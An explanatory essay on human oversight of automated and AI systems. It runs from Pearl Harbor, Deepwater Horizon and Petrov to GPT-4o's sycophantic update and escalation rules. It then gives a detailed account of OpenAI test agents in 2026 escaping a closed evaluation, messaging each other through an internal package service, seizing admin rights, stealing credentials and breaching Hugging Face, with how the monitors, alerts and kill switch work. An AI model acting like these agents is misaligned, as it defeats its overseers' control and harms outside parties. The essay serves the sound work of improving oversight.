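Tyler was a fighter pilot on his second shift at the centre, and the only officer there. When a member of the Roberts Commission asked what his role had been, he replied, "I did not know what my duties were." Before the plotters left, he had noticed marks north of Oahu on their records. The marks had looked to him like "the usual thing", although he had seen the board in use only once before.

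Major Kenneth Bergquist, who ran operations for the fighter command, had put him there. In the Army Pearl Harbor Board's *Testimony of Colonel Kenneth P. Bergquist*, he explained that headquarters had ordered the radar stations to run from 4 to 7, and he saw no point in running them if nobody used the information. He sent officers mainly so they could learn. He had a vague idea that they should call him if they got into trouble, but he could not remember whether he had told them so.

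Tyler also had an explanation ready. According to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser, a friend in bomber command had told him that when a local radio station played Hawaiian music all night, American bombers were flying in from the mainland and using the broadcast to find the island. Tyler had heard the music as he drove to work. The clue was reliable, and a dozen B-17 bombers were approaching.

The bombers Tyler expected from San Francisco did not fit the echo's direction very well. The shortest route from there reaches Oahu from about 54° east of north, and the echo was at 3°. Yet the National WWII Museum's *Kermit Tyler* describes the reported course as almost a direct line from San Francisco, and Elliott too thought bombers would normally come from there. Tyler seems to have noticed some mismatch. He told the Roberts Commission that he thought the planes were off course and "maybe working out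 some problem".

As far as anyone knew, the radar sets in Hawaii had also never picked up an enemy aircraft. On weekday mornings Lockard had tracked patrols, practice flights and the Clipper, a passenger flying boat.

The information centre was supposed to have liaison officers from the Navy, the bomber command and other services, who would say whether an aircraft on the board was theirs. Bergquist and his colleagues had asked for these officers at a conference on 24 November, but got none before the attack. According to the National Park Service's *Opana Mobile Radar Site*, Tyler later told an interviewer that the centre had "no identification people on staff yet". He could still have telephoned Bergquist or the bomber command, but he believed his explanation and saw no need to check it.

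A correct reading would not have saved the fleet by itself. The Army's fighters were on four-hour alert, and the ammunition for its anti-aircraft guns was stored some distance from the guns, according to the *Dorn Report on Kimmel and Short* (1995). Half an hour's warning might have been enough to get ships' crews to their guns. The track would also have shown the Navy where to look for the Japanese carriers, but nobody in the Army passed it on that day. Historians quoted by the Star-Advertiser call this a serious error.

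#### Did General Short undervalue radar?

In *Pearl Harbor Ghosts*, Thurston Clarke claims that Lieutenant General Walter Short, the Army commander in Hawaii, did not understand radar and was unconvinced of its value. Clarke thinks this explains the radar stations' limited hours, the four-hour alert, and the Army's failure to set up approach lanes that would have separated friendly aircraft from hostile ones.

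Bergquist's testimony supports the first half of the claim. He said he got very little cooperation from the Army's headquarters in Hawaii, mainly because of a "lack of education" about what air defence could do. Headquarters had also let the Signal Corps keep control of the radar stations until they were finished, which he believed delayed the system by about a month. His side had lost that dispute, so he was not a neutral witness.

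Short would not have been unusual if he knew little about radar. Commander William Taylor, an American who had flown fighters for the British under radar direction, came to Hawaii to advise on the information centre. He told the Hart Inquiry (1944) that very few officers in either the Army or the Navy knew anything about the subject. In Washington in 1940, he had been unable to interest naval aviation staff in using radar to direct fighters. He estimated that without radar direction, his unit off Norway would have intercepted no more than a tenth of the German bombers.

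The claim that Short saw no value in radar is weaker. Time's *Pearl Harbor Report* says that he wrote to General George Marshall, the Army's chief of staff, who replied that the National Park Service opposed warning stations that would spoil the view. Short is unlikely to have taken the matter to Marshall if he thought radar was useless. He also said later that he had chosen the hours around dawn because he thought they were the most dangerous.

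The fighters' alert level has another explanation. On 27 November Washington warned Short that hostile action was possible at any moment. Within an hour he chose the first of his three levels of alert, which guarded against sabotage. The Army Pearl Harbor Board's chapter *Critical Period* quotes his reasons: he thought the War Department expected nothing worse than sabotage, a higher alert would have disrupted training, and he took Washington's lack of objection to his report as approval. Short was defending himself, but these reasons would explain the four-hour alert whatever he thought of radar. The evidence best supports a narrower claim, that his headquarters did not grasp how much a radar station depends on the people who identify its echoes and direct the fighters.

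### Were the warnings buried in noise?

In *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962), the best-known explanation of the surprise, the historian Roberta Wohlstetter argued that American officials had plenty of true signals of Japan's intentions, but that these were mixed with much more noise, meaning information that was irrelevant or pointed elsewhere. They picked out whatever fitted their expectations. The signals that had mattered became obvious only after the attack, an effect that psychologists now call hindsight bias.

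The messages that reached Hawaii partly support her view. The Navy's "war warning" of 27 November named the Philippines, Thailand, the Kra Peninsula and Borneo as likely targets. Earlier in 1941, senior officers had put an air attack first in their written list of dangers to Hawaii, yet after 7 December the same officers testified that they had not expected one. The Army Pearl Harbor Board concluded in *Critical Period* that they must have expected it. But people may sign a plan that lists a danger and still not think of it when someone reports a strange radar echo, and that explanation seems at least as likely.

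Wohlstetter's critics reply that the decisive signals did not exist. David Kahn, a historian of codebreaking, argued in the 1990s that no message the Americans had intercepted and read pointed to an attack on Pearl Harbor, so better analysis of those messages would not have revealed it. Other scholars, such as Ariel Levite and Erik Dahl, have also stressed the lack of precise warning. Officers also did not always share the information they had. Admiral Husband Kimmel, who commanded the fleet, learned on 2 December that naval intelligence had lost track of several Japanese carriers, but he did not tell Short, according to the *Dorn Report on Kimmel and Short*.

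Opana doesn't fit either account very well. The National WWII Museum's *The Three Missed Tactical Warnings That Could Have Made a Difference* complains that the literature usually underplays the warnings of that last morning. Lockard called it "a rather dull morning", and no other echoes hid the largest one he had ever seen. Tyler had a true signal and accepted that the aircraft were real. His mistake came from other true information, about the bombers. More sensitive radar would not have helped him, but a bomber liaison officer who had the bombers' timetable might have.

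### The pressure test on Deepwater Horizon

Tyler spent only a few moments on his explanation, but a group of experienced people on the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon discussed theirs at length and still got it wrong.

On 20 April 2010 the rig's crew was finishing BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico and needed to know whether the cement at the bottom was keeping oil and gas out. They ran a negative-pressure test, in which the crew lowers the pressure inside the well below that of the surrounding rock, closes the well and watches the gauges. If the cement holds, the pressure stays at zero. The crew repeatedly released the pressure in the drill pipe, but it kept coming back because the well was leaking. The gauge correctly showed the pressure finally reaching 1,400 pounds per square inch.

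According to the US National Commission that investigated the Deepwater Horizon disaster, one of the rig's senior drillers attributed the pressure in the drill pipe during a test of the well to a "bladder effect". He thought heavy fluid above a closed rubber seal was pressing down on it and squeezing the fluid underneath. The crew and BP's supervisors then tried the test on a second pipe, the kill line, which led to the same space below the seal. Nothing flowed from it for 30 minutes, although the pressure in the drill pipe was still 1,400 psi. They accepted the kill line's result and declared the test a success. Less than two hours later the well blew out, and the explosion and fire killed 11 men.

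The experts the Commission consulted rejected the bladder theory. Both pipes led to the same space, so fluid squeezed from above would have raised the pressure in both, and the zero reading on one of them counted against the theory. A blockage or a closed valve in the kill line could have produced the zero. The crew tried to decide which gauge to believe when they needed to explain why the two disagreed.

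The driller who offered the theory died that night, so the only accounts of what he said come from others who were there. The Commission also found that neither the industry nor the government had a standard procedure for the test, and that the companies had not trained the crew to interpret it. The operators at Three Mile Island also had a correct reading that nobody had taught them to interpret.

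### Petrov and the Soviet satellites

Stanislav Petrov faced the opposite problem, an alarming reading that was false. On 26 September 1983 he was a lieutenant colonel on duty at the command centre of the Soviet satellite warning system, south of Moscow. Shortly after midnight the system reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, then four more. Petrov told his superiors it was a false alarm. Investigators later blamed sunlight reflected from high clouds, which the satellites had misidentified as a rocket's flame.

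In interviews from the late 1990s onwards, Petrov gave several reasons for judging the warning false. He expected a real American attack to begin with hundreds of missiles, not five. The system had entered service only the year before, and he knew it had faults. Ground radar showed nothing, although missiles would have taken some minutes to rise high enough for it to detect them. He also described a gut feeling, and told one interviewer he had been only about half sure.

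Unlike Tyler, Petrov was an engineer who had worked on the system and its instructions, so he could take seriously the possibility that the satellites were wrong. The report also didn't match his idea of what a real attack would look like. But this reasoning was weak in places, since an attack could have begun with a few missiles meant to destroy command centres before the main strike. Petrov was right, but the same reasoning might have led him to dismiss a real attack.

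Petrov's story also rests heavily on his own word. A retired Soviet general, Yury Votintsev, confirmed in the 1990s that the false alarm had happened and Petrov was on duty. But Petrov's thoughts are known only from what he said many years later, and by his own account he did not fill in his log during the alarm, for which his superiors reprimanded him. How close the world came to war is also uncertain. Russia's mission to the United Nations stated in 2006 that no single officer could have started or prevented a nuclear exchange, because a decision to launch required confirmation from several systems. The Russian government had its own reasons to say so, but Petrov's duty was to report, and others would have had to decide whether to launch.

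### Why supervising a machine is hard

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist, explained in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) why people in Petrov's position are often badly prepared. A designer automates a task because the machine does it better than a person, and asks a person to check that the machine is doing it properly. After about half an hour, people are poor at watching for rare events. They also lose skills they no longer use, and the designer leaves them the situations that were too difficult to automate. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automation, which rarely needs anyone to step in, may require the most spending on training.

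Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley classified the resulting errors in *Humans and Automation* (1997). Misuse is relying on automation too much, for instance by failing to check it. Disuse is neglecting automation that works, often after many false alarms have caused alert fatigue. Abuse occurs when managers or designers automate a task without considering how that affects the people involved. These terms describe how much someone trusts a machine, so they don't quite cover Tyler, who trusted the radar but misjudged what it had detected.

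Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick measured misuse of automation in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999). Eighty students did a simulated flying task that included watching gauges, which were always correct. Half the students also had a computer aid that told them when something needed attention. On six occasions the aid missed an event that the gauges showed. Students with the aid responded to 59% of these events, and students without it to 97%. On six others the aid recommended an action that the gauges contradicted, and students followed it about 65% of the time. Psychologists call this overreliance automation bias. The participants were not pilots and no lives were at stake, but the experiment separates the effect of the aid from any difficulty in reading the gauges.

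A trial with doctors suggests that training in AI doesn't remove automation bias. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi and colleagues gave six written cases and access to a language model's advice to 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a course on using AI. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three cases. These doctors scored 73% on diagnosis, compared with 85% for those who saw only sound advice. The study was small and used written cases, and it could not show how often real advice contains such errors.

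Budzyń and colleagues (2025) looked for the loss of skill that Bainbridge predicted. They studied four Polish clinics that had introduced an AI system to mark possible growths on the screen during colonoscopies, and compared colonoscopies done without the AI before and after its introduction. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% after. The study was not a randomised trial, so changes in the patients or in the doctors' workload may explain part of the fall. If the drop reflects lost skill, a clinic would notice it only when the AI failed or was unavailable.

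People who supervise AI agents may adapt in a less worrying way. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new Claude Code users let the agent act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. They may have learned which moments need attention. However, the figures come from the company that sells the tool and do not show how many errors either group missed.

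### When the testers felt that something was off

In April 2025 OpenAI had to decide whether to trust favourable numbers or its own testers' vague misgivings about an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the company's checks before a release. Automated tests measure things like mathematics, coding and general usefulness. Safety tests mostly check for direct harm from malicious users. Staff who know the company's guidelines well spend time talking to the model in what OpenAI informally calls "vibe checks". Finally, an A/B test gives the new version to a small number of users and compares their ratings, preferences and usage with those of people using the old version.

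Before OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the automated test results generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They did not name sycophancy, which means flattering users and agreeing with them regardless of the truth, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for a while, but no test before release measured it. The company gave more weight to the users' response than to the testers' unease and released the update.

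The rollout ran from 24 to 25 April. By Sunday 27 April OpenAI could see that something was wrong. The model was endorsing people's doubts, fuelling their anger and urging impulsive actions. That night the company changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

*Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first explanation, attributes the model's sycophancy to giving too much weight to short-term feedback. OpenAI's longer account adds that several changes may have caused the problem together, although each had looked beneficial alone. One of them rewarded the model during training for answers similar to those users had given a thumbs-up. OpenAI believes the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

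The A/B test was probably so reassuring because thumbs-up ratings had helped to train the model and were also among the measures used to judge it. A model that had learned to please people would do well on such a test whether or not its answers were good for them. The test was a sound measure of what users liked, but OpenAI read it as evidence that the answers were good for them.

A hypothetical calculation shows how much weight the testers' unease and the A/B results should have had. Suppose one update in ten has a serious behavioural fault. Testers feel uneasy about 60% of the faulty updates and 20% of the sound ones, so their unease has a likelihood ratio of 3. If sycophantic updates do as well in A/B tests as sound ones, a good result has a likelihood ratio of 1 and should not change the estimate. The testers' unease therefore raises the odds of a fault from 1:9 to 1:3, a probability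 of 25%. That would justify spending some days finding out what the testers had noticed, though not abandoning the update.

OpenAI has not published how often its testers felt uneasy about updates that turned out to be harmless, and people remember the time the doubters were right. The company has since promised to add sycophancy tests and to block releases over behaviour problems even when A/B tests look good.

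### Trusting the instrument or the hunch

Operators can trust an instrument on a question only if its reading would change with the answer. The gauge on the drill pipe met this standard because a leaking well raises the pressure, but the A/B test's results would not have changed with whether the model was sycophantic.

Reliable hunches depend on practice with feedback. Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, psychologists who had long disagreed about intuition, concluded in 2009 that expert intuition is reliable only where there are regular patterns and people have had the chance to learn them. Tyler's sense that the board looked normal came from one earlier shift. OpenAI's testers had talked to many versions of its models, so their unease deserves more weight, although to develop reliable intuition they would also have needed to learn afterwards which versions were bad.

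Experienced workers can misjudge a new tool for their job. In 2025 METR randomly allowed or forbade AI tools on 246 programming tasks by 16 experienced developers. The developers took 19% longer with the tools, but afterwards believed the tools had made them about 20% faster. The tools have since changed, so the slowdown may no longer hold. The developers' misjudgement of their own speed is more likely to remain a problem, since nothing in their daily work would have corrected it.

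Acting on a hunch that something is wrong usually causes a delay, while acting on a hunch that everything is fine can kill people, as it did on the rig. Petrov's case was an exception because a false alarm could also have been catastrophic. In most AI deployments, operators can therefore start an inquiry because of a vague worry, but they should have more than a vague reassurance before ending it.

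Often the operator need not choose between them, because a harmless explanation can be checked. If the planes were B-17s, the bomber command would have known roughly when and from where they were due. If the warehouse company has been hiring, its personnel office will recognise the names on the payslips, and the bank's reviewer can, with the clients' consent, find out in an afternoon.

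## Who acts on an alert, and when work stops

While the bank's reviewer spends an afternoon finding out whether the warehouse company has been hiring, the agent keeps approving applicants. At 2,000 applications a day, it may approve several hundred more before she has an answer. Someone has to decide whether the agent should keep working in the meantime, and the bank should know who that is before the alert arrives. An escalation rule specifies who receives which alerts, how long they have to decide, and what happens to the system if they can't decide in time.

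### Knight Capital's 97 emails

Knight Capital, one of the largest traders of American shares, had warnings but no such rule. In late July 2012 it installed new software on the servers that sent its orders to stock exchanges, but a technician missed one of the eight. That server still contained an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. According to a 2013 order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), an internal system sent 97 emails about the fault to a group of staff between about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August and the market's opening at 9:30. The emails included the name of the order system and the error description "Power Peg disabled".

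Once trading began, the eighth server sent orders again and again, because the old function could no longer detect when it had filled a customer's order. In 45 minutes Knight made more than four million trades in 154 stocks while trying to fill 212 customer orders. It lost over $460 million.

Knight had not designed these emails as alerts or assigned anyone to review them, and staff generally did not review them when they arrived. A reader would also have needed to know what Power Peg was, because the word "disabled" sounds more reassuring than alarming. But 89 minutes was probably long enough to find an engineer who remembered it.

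Knight also had no adequate procedure for responding once the trouble was obvious. Its engineers tried to diagnose the fault while the system went on trading. They removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working correctly, which set off the old function on those servers too. A rule to disconnect first and diagnose afterwards would have prevented much of the loss.

### What an escalation rule contains

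An escalation rule for the bank's agent might look like this:

| Severity | Example | Who decides | Time limit | If nobody decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | One approval lacks a required check | The clerk on the queue | Next working day | The file returns to the queue |
| Medium | Approvals from one employer triple in a week | Head of onboarding, or a named deputy | 4 hours | The agent stops handling that employer's payslips |
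| High | The agent uses an account it has no permission to use | Duty manager, day or night | 30 minutes | The agent stops |

The severity levels should reflect how bad things would be if the alert were true. If the bank ranks alerts by how likely they are to be true, an alert about a rare and dangerous event will end up at the bottom, because most alerts about rare events are false.

The rule has to name a person, and a deputy for when that person is asleep or on holiday. If an alert goes to an address that reaches twenty people, each of them may assume that someone else will deal with it. The named person also needs permission to stop the agent without first asking the manager whose targets depend on it. Otherwise the manager makes the decision, and the time limit has to include the time it takes to reach the manager.

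What happens by default matters most when the evidence is ambiguous, which is also when people find it hardest to decide. Suppose p is the probability that the alert is real, H is the harm per hour if it is real and the agent keeps running, and C is the cost per hour of a pause. Pausing is better than waiting when

p × H > C, or p > C/H

If a pause costs the bank £500 an hour in delays and overtime, and a real fraud costs £20,000 an hour, the bank should pause whenever the probability of fraud exceeds 2.5%. So it can be right to stop the agent over an alert that is almost certainly false. This assumes that a pause prevents the fraud losses and does no harm beyond the £500 an hour. In a hospital that relies on a system to watch its patients, pausing the system may do more harm than leaving it running with a real fault. The hospital's default should then be to keep the system running and send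 a person to the bedside.

Pausing only the affected session lowers C because other sessions can continue. OpenAI built a monitor that does this for a model that works alone for long periods. The monitor can pause a session and alert the user, who can let the model continue if the alarm was false. But the user wants the job finished and may dismiss the alarm too readily, so for severe alerts it would be safer to have someone else approve the restart.

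### The warnings before the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can find and exploit security flaws, and should have had no access to the internet. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. Readers can follow the warnings from one group of staff to the next in the technical report that OpenAI published in August.

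The agents had been leaving notes for each other since mid-May in Artifactory, an internal service that supplied them with software packages. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using this improvised message board and saw agents reaching the internet when they should not have. OpenAI's report mentions no decision that followed. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which draws on a talk by OpenAI staff, the company began training a new, "highly persistent" model on 11 June, which had access to the same service and could read what earlier models had left there. Stopping work in May to clear the board would therefore have removed notes that the later model could learn from.

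On 27 June, two weeks before the breach, a security tool raised an alert about scanning on the internal network. The responders traced the scanning to an ExploitGym run and found that its agents were using Artifactory to exchange messages and move through the network. The on-call staff knew this but advised that there was no need to stop the run. They seem not to have known that agents had obtained administrator rights over Artifactory the evening before, since OpenAI describes that discovery only in its account of July.

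OpenAI does not explain why they let the run continue. They may have thought that a hacking test would produce activity that looked like hacking. That explanation has the same weakness as the bank reviewer's belief about Christmas hiring. It accounts for the alert but does not show that the activity was confined to the test. The agents' task was to break into targets inside the test, and the package service was not one of them.

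The next warning came when the agents used Artifactory so heavily that it became unavailable late on 4 July. An alert followed on 5 July, and this time the responders found an unauthorised administrator account and other signs that the agents had taken control of the service. OpenAI took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials, rebuilt the service over the next day and reported the flaw to the software's maker. Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July. The leaders responsible for detection and response did not know that the message board existed and did not grasp the significance of the agents' communication.

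On-call responders had identified the board eight days before the outage alert, but this information had not reached the people who decided whether to resume. According to Willison's timeline, OpenAI deleted the messages after the outage. Whoever deleted them may have thought they were left over from the attack. The leaders approved a software repair that closed the known route to the internet, but the agents were still just as inclined to look for another. They were on the internet again at 00:06 UTC on 8 July, less than a day after the evaluations resumed.

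The agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, and no alert at OpenAI led anyone to notice. Hugging Face discovered the intrusion itself and disclosed it publicly on 16 July. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was affected. Hugging Face did not yet know who had attacked it. OpenAI's responders knew that OpenAI's agents had recently taken over an internal service, but nobody had connected that to the intrusion.

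At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, OpenAI's security tool flagged unusual requests connected with Artifactory. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, more than five and a half hours later. The agents kept working in the meantime, and at 14:43 they stole credentials that let them read 956 stored secrets. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, these included credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool.

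Responders connected the incident to Hugging Face on 20 July, partly by luck. They found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with another company, and asked Hugging Face to replace the credentials. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because its attacker had stolen them. It also told OpenAI that it had found the address of OpenAI's package service in its own investigation. OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July.

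This account depends heavily on OpenAI. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigated independently, but OpenAI asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). No outsider has therefore published a check of the decisions in May and June, or of the responses to the alerts of 5 and 19 July. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complains that OpenAI's report contains almost none of its employees' reasoning. This is a serious gap because the crucial question about 27 June is what the on-call staff were thinking. The answer may still come out, because Alabama's attorney general has issued a subpoena and 15 state attorneys general have asked OpenAI for more detail (CyberScoop, *OpenAI*).

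OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response. The company presumably handled many other alerts that summer that came to nothing. But the responders on 27 June correctly identified what the agents were doing at the time. They had no rule that such findings should lead to a pause, or at least a report to someone senior. Staff who see no action taken on odd behaviour may also come to accept it, which sociologists call the normalisation of deviance.

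### The rule OpenAI adopted

OpenAI's new rule covers alerts from software that monitors its models' chains of thought and tool use. The company aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity. The most severe alerts, such as those for a breach of a critical security boundary, page staff at any hour, and the people paged may end the experiment. If the safety, security and research teams cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

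The last provision changes the question responders must answer. On 27 June the on-call staff apparently asked whether the activity was serious enough to justify stopping, and decided it was not. Under the new rule they would have had to ask whether the alert was false. Their own investigation had shown it was true, so they would have had to pause the run if the alert counted as severe. It might not have, because it concerned a network scan during a hacking test. OpenAI says it is still developing its definitions of severity, and that they will cover behaviours including attempts to get around boundaries and unauthorised coordination between agents.

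The rule would also have helped on 19 July. If staff had received a page within 30 minutes of the 12:03 alert and then used their full 30 minutes, they would have paused the run by 13:03, 100 minutes before the agents started reading the stored secrets at 14:43.

OpenAI also promised to specify which teams must take part in a response, and who may pause work, isolate systems, notify outsiders and approve a restart. Approval to restart is easy to overlook. In July, OpenAI resumed its evaluations once the package service was working again, but it would have been better to also ask whether the agents would repeat what they had done.

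People can meet the 30-minute limit simply by calling an alert false. They have a reason to do so, because pausing a large training run is expensive and visible, and dismissing an alert has no consequences that day. The word "conclusively" is meant to prevent this, but someone has to check the dismissals. OpenAI could have a separate team review a random sample of dismissed alerts each month and publish the share that turned out to be real.

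#### September's test

A real case soon tested the rule. In September, a research model in training found a way to reach an outside chatbot from an environment that should have been closed. OpenAI's monitors flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*.

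NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* reports that the reviewer acknowledged the alert, but the run did not stop automatically and staff shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later. OpenAI said the failure of the automatic stop had caused "confusion around whether it should have been stopped".

CyberScoop had reported in August that unresolved problems would automatically pause the work, but OpenAI's report says only that the company expects teams to pause it, and that it was working on a way to end evaluations when nobody answers a page. In September, people seem to have assumed that because the work had not stopped automatically, it did not need to stop. An organisation that has both an automatic default and a human decision-maker needs to tell its staff what to do when the automatic part fails. At the bank, the instruction could be that the duty manager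 switches the agent off if it is still running after 30 minutes.

OpenAI paused the training of its most advanced models for 11 days after this incident and resumed on 1 October. It has since built a way to stop jobs centrally. Each research job receives an identification number, and the software that runs the model checks with a central service, called Control Room, whether that job may continue. When someone stops a job, the model stops producing output for it within 35 seconds. OpenAI's *Control Room* adds that models also stop if the central service fails.

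When Control Room stops a research job, the surrounding program may continue to run but cannot get anything more from the model, according to CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research*. The stop therefore doesn't depend on the job obeying an instruction. OpenAI has published no independent test of the system, and no figures on how often it has stopped a job or how many of those stops followed false alerts. The 35 seconds begin only when a person or a monitor gives the instruction to stop. If most of the delay in September came from people deciding whether to stop, a faster switch would have done little to shorten it.

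Monitoring also adds delay. For its most advanced training runs and for internal use of Codex, its programming agent, OpenAI has a model review the agent's work at the end of each turn and whenever the agent condenses its earlier work. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* reports that the company is moving towards reviews at least every 30 minutes. An agent could then act for up to 30 minutes before a review, staff might hear of it 30 minutes later, and they would have another 30 minutes to decide. The rule therefore allows about an hour and a half between a dangerous action and a pause, even if everyone follows it. September's alert and review were much faster, but agents can do a lot in an hour and a half. In the Hugging Face breach, they went from testing a way to run commands on the company's servers to first running one in about 36 minutes.

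### Would the new monitors have caught it in time?

OpenAI claimed in August that its current monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, but it was not running them on the evaluation. *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (OpenAI, 2026), published in October, reports that OpenAI replayed the recorded activity with the new monitors, which alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped and over 30 hours before the breach.

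By then the system had several stages. Probes on the model's activations screen some of the traffic using little compute, and OpenAI also passes on a random 5% of the traffic the probes do not flag. A model then reads the agent's recent reasoning and actions. If it finds something suspicious, an investigating agent reviews the full history, and in sensitive cases the system compares that history with network logs before alerting a person.

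The replay is useful evidence that the agents' behaviour was visible in the records, but weaker evidence that the monitors would have caught it at the time, because the people who improved them knew what had happened. OpenAI's report acknowledges the benefit of hindsight when it describes how staff searched old transcripts, but not when it describes the monitors now in use. It would be more convincing to replay incidents that the monitors' designers had never seen, mixed with ordinary runs. Publishing the number of false alerts would also help, because monitors sensitive enough to flag anything would have passed this replay too.

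The times that OpenAI published in August raise another question about the claim. Agents obtained the first confidential data from a Hugging Face server at 04:38 UTC on 11 July. Measured back from there, the main earlier events were:

| Event | Time (UTC) | Hours before the breach |
|---|---|---|
| Agents reach the internet from the rebuilt service | 8 July, 00:06 | 77 |
| Agents run code in a customer's application at Modal, a cloud company | 9 July, 08:30 | 44 |
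| Agents use leaked credentials to store files with another company | 9 July, 18:59 | 34 |
| The replayed monitors raise an alert | Not given | "more than 30" |

If the alert had come half an hour after the agents first reached the internet, OpenAI could have claimed a lead of about 76 hours. OpenAI probably dates the escape to a later event, perhaps on the night of 9 July, when an agent broke out of its own test machine and got past the network controls. That may be reasonable, but OpenAI also said, according to The Tribune, that the warning would have let responders intervene well before the models could access external services. An alert only a little over 30 hours before the breach would have come after the agents had used both of the other companies' services. The statement can still be true if the alert came much earlier, or if OpenAI meant only Hugging Face. OpenAI could settle this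 by publishing the time of the alert.

The September escape is a better test of detection because the monitors' designers had not studied that kind of escape, and the monitors caught it. But a single success cannot rule out a poor detector with much confidence, since a monitor that catches only one escape in twenty has a 5% chance of catching any given one. OpenAI may also not know about escapes that its monitors missed.

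Judging by September, an early alert in July might have led to a shutdown within two and a half hours, leaving more than 27 hours before the breach. So OpenAI is probably right that its staff would have had time, as long as they decided to stop the run. On 27 June they had two weeks and decided not to stop. The monitors could have made the alert earlier and clearer, but the July outcome would have depended just as much on the new rule about pausing.

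Outside scrutiny of the monitors is limited so far. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI*, nobody independent has published a validation of the replay. РБК-Украина's *ИИ может взломать систему изнутри* ("AI can hack a system from the inside") reports that METR and Redwood Research tested OpenAI's safety systems for three weeks and found a number of weaknesses. The article also reports that the system can now automatically stop affected work in critical cases, pending an investigation. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, presents monitoring as one of several protections, along with isolation, the training of safer models, and safeguards that block dangerous requests.

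### Tumbler Ridge

In the Hugging Face case, pausing the work would have meant lost computing time and some delay for OpenAI. The decision is harder when acting on an alert means sending the police to someone's home.

On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people, most of them at the secondary school, in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then died by suicide. OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account in June 2025. It said that its abuse detection, which combines automated tools with human investigators, had identified the account for misuse "in furtherance of violent activities". The company considered informing the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) but decided against it, and contacted them after the shooting.

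The Wall Street Journal reported that the user had described scenarios involving gun violence over several days, and that about a dozen employees discussed what to do. Some wanted to tell the police. OpenAI's threshold at the time was a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others, and the company concluded the account did not meet it. Unlike Knight Capital, OpenAI had people who read the alert, a rule to apply and someone to make the decision. People dispute whether the threshold was right.

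OpenAI argues for a high threshold because referring too many users would invade their privacy and could distress young people and their families, especially if officers arrive unannounced. The low base rate of attacks supports this. Suppose a company bans 2,000 accounts a year in one country for violent content, and one belongs to someone who will later attack people. If it refers every case, police will visit 1,999 people who were writing fiction, venting anger or describing thoughts they would never act on. If skilled reviewers can narrow the list to 100 and have a 60% chance of keeping the future attacker on it, police will still visit about 166 other people for each attacker they reach. Some of those people will be in a mental health crisis, when a visit from armed officers can be dangerous. Others may stop telling a chatbot about violent thoughts, so it can no longer urge them to seek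 help.

The case against the old threshold is that a test of whether an attack is "imminent" will miss anyone whose plans take months to form, unless somebody reviews the case again later. A person planning an attack also has no reason to tell a chatbot the place and date. About eight months passed between the ban and the shooting, so the staff may have been right that no attack was imminent in June. By banning the account, OpenAI also ended its ability to monitor the user, or thought it had. The attacker had opened a second account, which the company found only after the police released the attacker's name.

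The threshold also depended on the company being able to judge the danger from its own records. The RCMP said after the attack that officers had visited the family's home several times over mental health concerns, and that police had seized firearms there about two years earlier and later returned them to their lawful owner. OpenAI did not have this information, and the police did not know about the conversations. Combining these records, each of which may have looked like many others, might have raised the estimated risk considerably. Nobody can say whether a referral in June would have prevented the attack the following February.

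Canada's federal private-sector privacy law allows an organisation to disclose personal information without consent in an emergency that threatens someone's life, health or security, but does not require it to. The law therefore left the decision to the company, which applied its own threshold.

OpenAI changed that threshold within weeks. In a letter on 26 February to Evan Solomon, the federal minister responsible for AI, it said it had made its criteria more flexible because a user may pose a risk without discussing the target, means and timing of an attack. It said it would have referred the account under the new criteria. It also promised a direct contact for Canadian police, help from mental health and behavioural experts in difficult cases, and better detection of banned users who return.

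This last statement resembles the claim about the replayed monitors, because OpenAI wrote the new criteria knowing which account they had to cover. To judge the criteria, the public would need to know how many other accounts OpenAI now refers to the police and what the police find. If OpenAI refers many accounts, each referral in which the police find nothing strengthens the privacy objection.

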